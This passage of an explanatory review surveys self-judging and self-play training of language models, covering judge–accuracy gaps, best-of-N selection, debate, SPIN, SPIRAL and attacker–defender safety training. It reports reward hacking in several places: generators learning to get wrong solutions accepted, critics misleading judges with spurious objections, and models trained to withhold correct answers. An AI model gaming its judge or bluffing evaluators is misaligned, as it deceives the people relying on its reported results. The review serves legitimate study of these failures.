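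In the three inflated runs, the share of answers that hit the length limit also rose, from 14% to between 40% and 44%, compared with 12% and 23% in the other two runs. A developer could notice this rise without reference answers, although good training can also make answers longer.

### Dependence on low accuracy

Zhou proposes that the gap between acceptance rate and accuracy can never exceed 1 minus accuracy, and presents this as a falsifiable prediction of which settings are at risk. The bound is true, but no experiment could falsify it, because an acceptance rate can't exceed 1. The gap reaches this limit when the judge accepts every answer. After self-play training, the four Qwen3 models had reached between 76% and 93% of the largest gap their accuracy allowed.

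A large gap was possible because the experiment suppressed reasoning. Qwen3-4B solves about 93% of these problems when it can reason freely, and at that accuracy the gap couldn't exceed 7 points. The gap was much smaller on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It was also much smaller in a run with chain of thought (reasoning written out before the answer), though that result comes from only one seed. The 74-point gap is therefore weak evidence of how a reasoning model would do on school mathematics.

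The Qwen3-4B result is more informative about tasks on which a model is usually wrong, which are often the tasks a developer most wants to improve. Even for those tasks the comparison is imperfect, because Qwen3-4B could have solved most of the problems it was given with more room to reason. On a task beyond the model's ability, neither role knows the answer, and the judge could do even worse.

Zhou's work is also a single-author preprint on models of at most 14 billion parameters, so independent tests matter. Wang ran one on GSM8K in October 2026 without suppressing the worked solutions. He trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters with GRPO. The judges were separate, frozen models that saw no reference answers and replied only "Yes" or "No". The table shows some of his 12 combinations of generator and judge, and a control that rewarded correct answers.

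| Generator | Judge | Acceptance rate, before → after 150 steps | Accuracy, before → after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | OLMo-2, 1 billion | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
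| 1.5 billion | Reference answers | not applicable | 61% → 65% |

The acceptance rate rose in all 11 combinations for which Wang recorded it, but average accuracy never improved by more than 4 points during training. Accuracy fell sharply under the weaker judges, so a poor judge can make a generator less accurate as well as overrate it. Wang used no KL penalty, which may have made the falls steeper.

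His control is more informative than Zhou's because here the correct reward did help. On a larger test of 500 problems, it raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 5.4 points, so that model's lack of improvement under the judges was due to their verdicts. The 0.5-billion-parameter model showed no detectable gain under either kind of reward.

The accepted errors were mostly fluent solutions with a wrong set-up or an arithmetic slip, like the sum about the pictures, rather than strange strings that happen to trigger a "Yes". Larger judges from the same family were harder to fool. But Wang's generators were very small, he ran each combination only two to four times, and his paper is another single-author preprint. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, carried out the computations and wrote the text under his direction. None of his generators judged itself, so his results support the claim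 about reference-free judging but don't show any extra danger from sharing weights.

### Selection without training

In best-of-N selection, a generator writes N answers and the judge picks one, while the model's weights stay the same. Zhou used it to test whether selecting by the judge's verdict is enough to produce the gap. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and judged them itself. This time it could reason at length, so its low accuracy was due to the difficulty of the problems. Zhou used hidden tests to determine which programs worked.

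With one program per problem, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the share of programs that passed the tests was 20 percentage points. When the judge chose among 16 programs, the gap was 58.8 points (95% confidence interval 51 to 67). The share of chosen programs that passed barely changed, from 27% to 29%, so the acceptance rate must have risen from about 47% to about 88%.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) sets out the arithmetic behind this. Suppose each candidate is right with probability $p$, and the judge accepts right candidates with probability $\tau$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. The chance that it accepts any one candidate is $s = \tau p + f(1-p)$. If the system submits a random accepted candidate, then

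$$P(\text{some candidate accepted}) = 1-(1-s)^N$$

$$P(\text{submitted candidate right}) = \frac{\tau p}{s}\,\big[1-(1-s)^N\big]$$

As $N$ grows, the first probability approaches 1, but the second can't rise above $\tau p/s$. On a problem that the generator can't solve, $p$ is zero, so the submitted candidate is wrong however many attempts there are.

The Qwen3-1.7B judge accepted 44.5% of wrong programs. If it judged each candidate independently, it would accept at least one of four wrong programs 91% of the time and at least one of 16 more than 99.9% of the time. In practice, this probability rises more slowly because programs for the same problem resemble each other. Still, more attempts at an unsolvable problem mainly give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Training is a bigger risk than selection, because the generator can learn to produce a convincing error on its first attempt.

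The code result answers the objection about suppressed reasoning, at least for a small model on hard problems. Zhou found a similar effect, a gap of 35 points, when Ministral-3-8B chose among 16 of its own answers to each of 30 competition mathematics problems. This evidence is weaker because about a third of the answers had no readable final result.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had already seen scores inflate without training. One OpenAI model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, acted as both author and judge of college application essays, starting from 23 written by people. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and gave written feedback, which the author used to revise it. Human annotators later scored every version with the same grading guide as the judge, without knowing the essay's history.

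GPT-3.5 scored its revised essays far higher than human raters did. In the last round, the human scores fell while GPT-3.5's stayed high. Grammar and punctuation were the only criteria on which both sets of scores kept rising. Human scores for depth, detail and style levelled off or dropped. GPT-4 also overrated its own essays, but the human raters agreed that its later ones had improved.

Pan and colleagues suggest that author and judge rely on the same shortcuts because they are the same model. Two of their results show that this can't be the whole explanation, and the shared conversation apparently mattered more than the shared weights. When a fresh copy of the same model, GPT-3.5, scored each essay without seeing the earlier rounds, its scores stayed close to the human ones. When author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds, the difference between the judge's scores and the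 human scores was no longer statistically significant.

Starting the judge without the shared conversation might therefore be enough to fix the problem in essay revision. It wouldn't have fixed Zhou's self-play run, because the judge there already saw only a question and an answer, with no shared conversation to mislead it.

### Which errors carry over to new questions

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found that rewarded errors mostly did not carry over to new questions. They trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know", with separate models as judges. On the training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points. The models had mostly memorized particular wrong answers to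 particular questions.

Zhou's acceptance rates, by contrast, rose on questions the model had never trained on. The length of the answers may explain the difference. Yue and Vance asked for answers of a few words, which can't contain a persuasive argument, while Zhou's generator also wrote out its working. In Yue and Vance's experiments, the form of an answer did carry over to new questions. When they rewarded long answers, the models wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A model that learns to present solutions convincingly can do so with any mistake, whereas a specific error such as a wrong date may affect only the question it was learned on.

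A stricter judge would accept fewer wrong answers, but it can also reject correct ones and so train the model to withhold them. Yue and Vance raised one judge's threshold until it accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. Llama-3.1-8B had correctly answered 12 training questions about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire, and the strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. The researchers then tested the trained model on former-state capitals that were not in its training questions. It replied "I don't know" to 98% of the questions it could answer correctly before training. When the researchers blocked that reply, the model gave the correct capital for 94% of the questions it had refused to answer.

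A stricter judge makes fewer false positives but more false negatives (correct answers it rejects), so the gap in the gap identity can shrink while the model stops giving correct answers. The false negatives did so much damage here because they fell on one recognizable kind of question, which let the model learn to refuse all questions of that kind.

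## The case for giving the roles opposed rewards

Supporters of opposed rewards argue that self-judging goes wrong because no role is rewarded for exposing errors. They propose adding a role whose reward rises by exactly as much as the generator's falls, such as a critic that is rewarded more when the judge rejects an answer. The same network can still play both roles.

### What opposed rewards rule out

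Suppose one network writes an answer as the generator and then, under a second prompt, comments on it as the critic. A judge reads both texts and accepts the answer with probability $r$. The generator's reward is $r$ and the critic's is $1-r$. The table uses invented numbers, and each cell lists the generator's reward first and the critic's second.

| | Critic looks for errors | Critic praises the answer |
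|---|---|---|
| Generator works the problem out | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| Generator bluffs | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.1 |

If both roles earned $r$, they could settle into a pattern where the generator bluffs and the critic praises the bluff, each earning 0.9 without solving anything. With opposed rewards, the critic can raise its reward from 0.1 to 0.7 by looking for errors in the bluff. The generator can then raise its own reward from 0.3 to 0.8 by working the problem out. After that, neither role can gain by changing its behaviour alone, which makes this a Nash equilibrium.

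The two rewards add up to 1 in every cell, so no change in behaviour can raise both. (Subtracting 0.5 from each reward makes the game zero-sum without affecting any choice.) The roles therefore can't both gain from a degenerate convention, which is what would make it last.

But these rewards depend on the judge's decisions. Suppose the judge can't follow the criticism and accepts a criticized bluff 85% of the time instead of 30%. The generator's reward in that cell becomes 0.85 and the critic's becomes 0.15. The critic still does best by looking for errors, but the generator now does better by bluffing than by working the problem out, so it bluffs at equilibrium even though the rewards are as opposed as before.

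*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines the payoffs of a debate in the same way, with one player receiving the probability that a verifier accepts and the other the probability that it doesn't. It shows that the player arguing for the correct answer can always earn more if a suitable verifier exists for the question. It doesn't establish whether a language model is such a verifier.

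Opposed rewards also encourage false criticism. In the top row of the table, the critic earns 0.2 by attacking a correct answer and only 0.1 by praising it. Rewarding the critic for finding errors doesn't give it the ability to find them. If the network wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year, it will probably miss that mistake when it acts as the critic.

### Updating one network on two opposed rewards

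With tied weights, training can't simply maximize the total reward, because the total never changes. Let $R_0$ and $R_1=-R_0$ be the two roles' rewards in one game. Let $S_0$ and $S_1$ be the gradients, with respect to the shared weights, of the log-probability of everything each role wrote. Changing the weights changes how both roles play, so the gradient of any expected reward $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is $\mathbb{E}[(S_0+S_1)R]$. For the total this gives

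$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R_0+R_1]=\mathbb{E}\big[(S_0+S_1)(R_0+R_1)\big]=0$$

Practical methods therefore update each role on its own reward and treat the other role's behaviour as fixed:

$$g=\mathbb{E}\big[S_0R_0+S_1R_1\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(S_0-S_1)R_0\big]$$

This expression leaves out the terms $S_1R_0$ and $S_0R_1$, which would train each role to help its opponent. The remaining terms generally don't cancel.

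For example, suppose a player's expected reward is its own skill minus its opponent's, and a single shared weight sets the skill of both. The expected reward is then zero at every level of skill. But with the opponent held fixed, more skill means more reward, so both terms of $g$ push the shared weight up and the model improves.

A flat reward curve can therefore mean either steady progress or no progress. The updates don't optimize a single objective, so training can cycle through the same strategies, as when players switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

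*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses this update to train one model on both sides of two-player games. It also subtracts from each reward a running average of past rewards, kept separately for each game and role. The first player wins more often in tic-tac-toe, so without the subtraction, training would tend to reinforce whatever the first player wrote and discourage whatever the second player wrote, however well either had played.

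Without this adjustment, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With it, the reasoning stayed at roughly 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the score rose from 40% to 47%. So a loop with properly opposed rewards can still fail because of how the two updates combine.

### SPIN and its fixed target

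SPIN, which trains a model to tell human answers from its own, is the simplest adversarial case. Its two players are versions of the same network from consecutive training rounds. The older version is frozen, so SPIN doesn't update both at once.

Chen and colleagues derive the method from two separate steps. In the first step, the new player learns a scoring function $f$ that gives human answers $y \sim p_{\mathrm{data}}$ higher scores than answers $y' \sim p_t$ from the older model. In the second step, the opponent is updated to produce answers that score well under $f$, with a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$ for moving away from $p_t$. The best opponent is then proportional to $p_t\exp(f/\lambda)$, by the same algebra as in DPO.

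The method then restricts scoring functions to the form $f=\lambda\log(p_\theta/p_t)$, where $p_\theta$ is the model in training. Substituting this into the formula for the best opponent gives $p_\theta$ itself. Training the network to tell the answers apart therefore also produces the next opponent, so the second step is unnecessary. The resulting loss is the DPO loss with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. It is the average of $\ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the score $f$ of the human answer minus that of the older model's answer.

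Training stops once the model matches the human distribution. If $p_t=p_{\mathrm{data}}$, then $y$ and $y'$ come from the same distribution, so the average of $z$ is zero for any new model. Because $\ell$ is convex, the average of $\ell(z)$ is then at least $\ell(0)=\log 2$. The unchanged model already achieves this value, so no update can lower the loss.

If the distributions differ, a model equal to $p_{\mathrm{data}}$ would make the average of $z$ positive. For a small enough $\lambda$, that model's loss would be below $\log 2$, so there is still something to learn.

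Under idealized conditions, one round of training gives

$$p_{t+1}(y|x)\propto p_t(y|x)\left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(y|x)}{p_t(y|x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Suppose that a question has one possible right answer and one possible wrong answer, and that 80% of the human answers and 20% of the model's are correct. With $\lambda=2$, the model's accuracy rises to 50%, then 67%, then 74%. It approaches 80% without passing it, because the target stays fixed even as the opponent gets stronger each round. If the model started at 95%, the same formula would lower its accuracy to about 90% in the first round.

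In Chen and colleagues' experiments with SPIN, the gains shrank over four rounds. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2, with 2.7 points coming from the first round, 1.3 from the second, and about one from the last two together. SPIN has no judge for the generator to exploit, but the data limits how much the generator can improve.

### Games with exact rules

SPIRAL removes this limit by replacing human answers with games whose rules determine the winner. Liu and colleagues used tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (simplified poker with a three-card deck) and a simple negotiation game. The model writes out its reasoning before each move, and the only game reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Because the rules determine this reward, a bad move can't earn credit by sounding persuasive.

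The researchers then tested whether practising these games improved performance on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate 25,000 games played by Qwen3-32B, a larger model. The table shows average scores in per cent.

| Model | Before training | After imitating a larger model | After self-play on three games |
|---|---|---|---|
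| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Every model scored higher with self-play, although none of the games involved benchmark questions. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 43.4% after training on Kuhn poker alone, so most of its gain didn't depend on having several games. The three base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, but the two models already trained on instructions or reasoning gained only 2.0 and 1.4. Much of the improvement may come from base models learning to reason in an orderly way before answering, which the other two could already do.

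To see what had transferred, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify the reasoning in games and in mathematics. The trained model worked through cases one by one in 72% of late-training game records and 71% of mathematics solutions. It often calculated expected values in games (78%) but did so much less in mathematics (28%), where fewer problems call for it. These figures fit the idea that the games taught general habits, but they don't show that the habits caused the higher scores.

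The comparison with fixed opponents is better evidence for self-play itself. The model's performance collapsed when it trained against random moves. When it trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a Google model, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its benchmark scores levelled off below those from self-play. Liu and colleagues interpret the rising win rate as exploitation of a static opponent, but it could equally mean that the model was getting better at the game. The weaker transfer to the benchmarks is therefore more informative than the win rate.

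In self-play, the model's win rate against a copy from 16 steps earlier stayed between 50% and 53%. As in the skill example, the win rate alone couldn't show whether the model was improving.

### Debate before a judge

Most questions have no rules that pick a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two copies of a model to argue against each other before a human judge, who decides which gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that an honest debater can lead the judge to the one false step in a long argument, since a single step is easier to check than the whole argument. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) likewise describes a debate as eventually narrowing to a claim that is easy to verify.

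Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge limited to a short computation can settle problems in NP, those whose solutions are quick to check, by examining a proposed solution. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which researchers believe is a much larger class.

In an experiment in "AI safety via debate", the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two opposed agents chose the pixels. The agents could only reveal real pixels, whereas a language model can write false sentences.

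Later experiments with language models gave mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarize the experiments before their own. Debate helped when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. Kenton and an earlier team found in 2024 that, without that advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

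Carro and colleagues used two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with no debate training, as debaters. They argued for true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. By design, about half of the human judges started with a mistaken view of the topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

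AI judges benefited less. In one setting, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, a drop that was not statistically significant. These judges were far more accurate than the humans at the start, so there were fewer wrong answers for a debate to correct and more right ones it could overturn.

The experiments also gave some evidence that falsehoods can persuade judges more easily than truths. Carro and colleagues put several copies of one AI judge on a panel to discuss their verdicts. Correct minorities gave up the right answer more often than mistaken minorities adopted it, even when the correct minority had been more confident. The pattern reversed on panels of different models. These were arguments among judges, not debaters, but they show a weakness that a debater could learn to exploit.

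Training is the harder test, because the debaters can learn what misleads the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported an early success on multiple-choice reading questions, where debaters had to defend a wrong answer half the time.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, came closer to the generator–critic loop in the payoff table. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward.) They trained one model, in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, both to write solutions to competition-style mathematics problems and to criticize them. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which stayed frozen and saw no reference answers.

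The judge gives eight verdicts on each exchange, and the generator's reward is the fraction of verdicts in its favour. If six of the eight accept the solution, the generator receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Each batch contains examples of both roles, which update the same weights.

Without a critic, the generator soon learned to get wrong solutions accepted, and accuracy fell after an early peak. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed correlated with the truth for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the reward came from reference answers. Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between using the judge alone and rewarding with reference answers.

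Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more useful than the two extra points, because a developer without reference answers can't tell when to stop training. But debate training used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the generator, so some of the delay in reward hacking could come from slower training.

The result also depended on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote increasingly long objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. A judge that rejects nearly everything has a strongly negative judge–truth gap, the reverse of the inflated acceptance in self-judging. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a real error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict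 them.

Kenton and colleagues also describe a parallel experiment by Wells and colleagues on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters. The generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy for that model, so Wells and colleagues had to weaken it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. No one has yet tested that explanation.

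### Attackers and defenders

Safety training also has two natural opponents, an attacker that writes prompts meant to make a model misbehave and a defender that has to respond safely. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model in both roles, a method called Self-RedTeam. An external judge, WildGuard-7B, labels each exchange. The defender earns reward for harmless responses, and the attacker earns the opposite. Half of the starting prompts are harmless, and the defender loses reward for refusing them, so it can't win by refusing everything.

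Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium gives a safe response to every prompt. If some prompt produced an unsafe response, with a reward of −1, the attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1. But the defender could earn at least 0 by always refusing, so its original strategy wasn't its best one, which contradicts the equilibrium.

The proof covers only safety as measured by the reward model, and Liu and colleagues state that it doesn't guarantee training will reach an equilibrium. In one test, an automated, multi-turn attacker's success rate against Qwen2.5-14B fell only from 76% to 66%.

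They also compared joint training with training one role at a time. When they trained only the defender, its prompts came from a fixed collection. Some runs also included ordinary conversation examples to preserve general ability. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B.

| Training | Harmful responses, WildGuardTest | Harmful responses, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered | Win rate in general conversation |
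|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Defender only | 9.4% | 51.4% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Joint | 5.4% | 27.2% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Defender only, with ordinary examples | 12.2% | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Joint, with ordinary examples | 8.0% | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

Joint training produced fewer harmful responses than defender-only training, but also a few more refusals of harmless requests. During training, the defender-only model soon looked nearly perfect against its fixed prompts, while the jointly trained defender started worse and improved gradually. On new tests, the jointly trained defender did better. The comparison isn't quite equal, because joint training used about 50% more training samples.

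Training the attacker alone, against a defender that never changed, made its prompts repetitive. One tactic eventually made up 86% of them, whereas no tactic exceeded 30% when the two were trained together. An approach that worked against the fixed defender kept working, so training did not push the attacker to try others.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, use a similar loop, called Safety Self-Play, with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. An external language model scores each response from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully harmful). A score of 4 gives the attacker a reward of 0.75 and the defender 0.25. They didn't train either role alone, but they compared one shared model with two separate ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, six kinds of attack succeeded 1.3% to 3.0% of the time against the shared model and 4.9% to 7.1% against the separately trained defender. Sharing weights apparently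 helped here, perhaps because practice at attacking also taught the model what to refuse.

Wang and colleagues also store failed attempts and reuse them later in training. Without this replay, the two reward curves mirrored each other around 0.5, which they interpret as a cycle of forgetting. But the curves mirror each other because the two rewards always add up to 1. With replay, both curves rose, which is possible only if they average over different exchanges. The better evidence is that outside attacks succeeded more often, 4.3% to 5.8% of the time, when the researchers removed replay.

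Both methods give the attacker and the defender opposed rewards, but neither lets the trained model decide who won. (*The Alignment Waltz* (2025) also trains two agents for safety, but rewards them for a common goal.) In *Hallucination Self-Play* by Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), the judge is one of the players. A detector and a generator start from the same base model, and the generator learns to write unsupported claims that are increasingly hard to detect. The detector supplies the generator's reward and then trains on the harder cases. Before self-play starts, however, the detector trains on human-written labels.

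## The case for evidence from outside the model

Where opposed rewards worked well, the verdict came from something the trained model didn't control, such as the rules of poker or a separate judge. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) argues that a loop can't keep improving without an outside source like this. In its account, closed loops stall because errors compound when a model trains on its own unchecked questions and answers. They also stall because a proposer and a solver with the same knowledge can't really challenge each other.

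### The limit on information

Let $W$ be some set of facts about the world, and let $M_t$ be the model after $t$ rounds of self-training. The mutual information between them is

$$I(W;M)=\sum_{w,m}p(w,m)\log_2\frac{p(w,m)}{p(w)\,p(m)}$$

This is the average number of bits by which knowing the model reduces uncertainty about the facts. It is zero if the two are independent.

With no outside input, each new model depends only on the previous one and on random numbers unrelated to $W$. Under that assumption, the data-processing inequality holds:

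$$I(W;M_{t+1})\le I(W;M_t)\le\dots\le I(W;M_0)$$

The proof splits the information that two successive models jointly hold about $W$ in two ways:

$$I(W;M_t)+I(W;M_{t+1}|M_t)=I(W;M_{t+1})+I(W;M_t|M_{t+1})$$

The second term on the left is zero, because the new model adds only random numbers to the old one. The last term can't be negative, so the new model holds no more information than the old one did.

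The assumption fails as soon as anything that depends on $W$ enters the loop, such as a human label or a retrieved document. A developer who runs the loop ten times and keeps the model with the best benchmark score also brings in outside information.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and the training text contains one report of the result, from a witness who is right 80% of the time. The model then has at most 0.28 bits of information about the toss. Over many such tosses, no amount of self-training can make it right more than 80% of the time.

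But the model may not be using all the information it has. If it repeats the report 70% of the time and contradicts it otherwise, it is right 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). Training it on its own most common answer would make it always repeat the report, raising its accuracy to 80% without adding any information. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) draws the same distinction: more computation can improve access to the information in the inputs but can't raise the limit that information sets on accuracy.

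### Sharpening

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) accept the inequality but argue that self-improvement is a gain in computation. A model may contain knowledge that it rarely expresses, and training can make that knowledge easier to reach. They call this sharpening, meaning that training shifts the model towards the answers that it rewards most itself. The reward could be a written grade, but their theory uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

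A model may not give its most probable answer, because it generates one token at a time. Suppose it begins with "A" 60% of the time and with "B" 40% of the time. "A" leads to ten equally likely answers, so each has a probability of 6%. "B" leads to one answer 90% of the time, so that answer has a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, starts with "A" and misses the most probable answer. Finding that answer is NP-hard in the worst case, but computing the probability of a given answer is easy.

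In experiments with seven models and six tasks, Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers to each question and kept the most probable one. This often beat greedy decoding. On competition mathematics, correct answers from Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, were noticeably more probable than wrong ones. Fine-tuning some of the models on the selected answers also improved their performance, so the gain doesn't always require drawing many answers to each new question.

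Selection works only if a good answer is among the samples. An answer with a probability of 36% will almost certainly appear in 50 samples, but one with a probability of 0.1% will appear only about 5% of the time. Huang and colleagues show that, in theory, reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can overcome this limit. Sharpening also reinforces confident mistakes, such as the leap-year error about 1900.

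Board games show how much skill computation alone can produce. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without using any human games. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rules and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe, so classical information theory implies that AlphaZero learned almost nothing. The best move in each position follows from the rules, but working it out can take an impractical amount of computation. Training did some of that computation and stored the results in the network.

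The rules of the game, not AlphaZero's network, determined who won, so the result was always correct. AlphaZero's success is good evidence that a model can gain skill through self-play without human data, but not that it can do so by relying on its own judgments.

### Learnable information

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of what a learner with limited computation can gain from data. Among all the models $P$ that such a learner could use, it takes the one that gives the shortest total description of the data $X$:

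$$P^*=\arg\min_P\Big\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2\tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big]\Big\}$$

Here $|P|$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and the other term is the number of bits needed to describe the data given the model. The length $|P^*|$ is called epiplexity and measures the structure that the learner can store and reuse. The other term measures what looks random to that learner. A million zeros have little structure or randomness, while a million coin flips have a lot of randomness but almost no structure.

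Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) apply this measure to self-play in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. They argue that a loop keeps improving only if the learnable information in its data grows from round to round. Problems that are too easy contain little structure, and ones that are too hard look like noise.

One paper sets out three requirements for self-play. The first is that proposing and judging should be easier than solving, so that a weaker proposer and judge can train a stronger solver. For example, a proposer can multiply 61 by 53 and ask for the factors of 3,233, so it knows the answer to a problem it might not be able to solve. The solver's gains must then carry over to the proposer and judge, or the problems will become too easy.

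The model's capacity must also grow, through more parameters or longer reasoning, because a model of fixed size can learn only a limited amount. Finally, the system must find new material that addresses its current weaknesses, because with a fixed collection of documents the loop would keep training on the same material.

Two small experiments accompany the argument, both using coding tasks modelled on *Absolute Zero*. The researchers estimate learnable information by training a model on the data and adding up how far its loss on first exposure exceeds its loss after training. Stronger proposers produced data with more learnable information. During self-play, learnable information fluctuated sharply instead of rising, while the solver got worse and the problems became repetitive. Absolute Zero checks answers by running code, so a reliable check didn't guarantee progress in these experiments.

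Liu and colleagues didn't train a system that meets all three requirements, so their main proposal remains untested. They also acknowledge that epiplexity is new, not widely validated and no substitute for measuring accuracy. Data can have learnable structure and still be false. For example, a textbook that always applied the wrong leap-year rule would be easy to learn from.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, use a simpler measure. They fit a small language model to the text from one round and check how much worse it predicts the next round's text. With a perfect fit, the difference equals the KL divergence between the two rounds' texts plus the change in their entropy. In a 15-round run of R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base, the difference fell to zero in round 3. Accuracy peaked in round 4 and started to decline in round 9.

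R-Zero has no outside check because it uses the solver's most common answers as labels. The decline is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which limits only what a model can gain. The measure could help decide when to stop, but a new kind of mistake would raise it as much as a new insight would.

### Evidence from running code

*Absolute Zero* uses no human-written problems but keeps an outside check. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to supply the missing part:

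- In deduction, it predicts the output from the program and the input.
- In abduction, it finds an input that produces the given output.
- In induction, it writes the program from examples of inputs and outputs and a short description.

Suppose the program squares a number and the output is 9. For the abduction task, both 3 and −3 are correct, because the checker runs the program on whatever input the solver produces. For the induction task, the solver gets only half of the examples and must write a program that also works on the other half, so it can't succeed just by listing the answers it was given.

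Every proposed program must run, produce the same output each time, and avoid certain packages that could damage the system. The first two requirements are the same checks as in Pu and colleagues' strict gate. The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a formatting error.

If the solver's average success rate on a valid task is $\bar r$, the proposer's reward is

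$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An impossible task earns no reward, unlike in Pu and colleagues' loop. But a task the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns 0.875, more than one it gets right half the time, so the formula favours very hard problems even though the stated aim is moderate difficulty.

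The table gives average benchmark scores in per cent. For comparison, it includes Open-Reasoner-Zero, which another group trained from Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 curated mathematics examples.

| Model | Code | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
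| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder with Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

Mathematics scores rose by 11 to 15 points, although all the training tasks were about code. *Absolute Zero* reports a lead of 1.8 points over the best earlier model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, but the leading Absolute Zero model was trained from the coder version of the base model, while Open-Reasoner-Zero was trained from the ordinary version. When Absolute Zero also started from the ordinary version, it finished 1.8 points behind.

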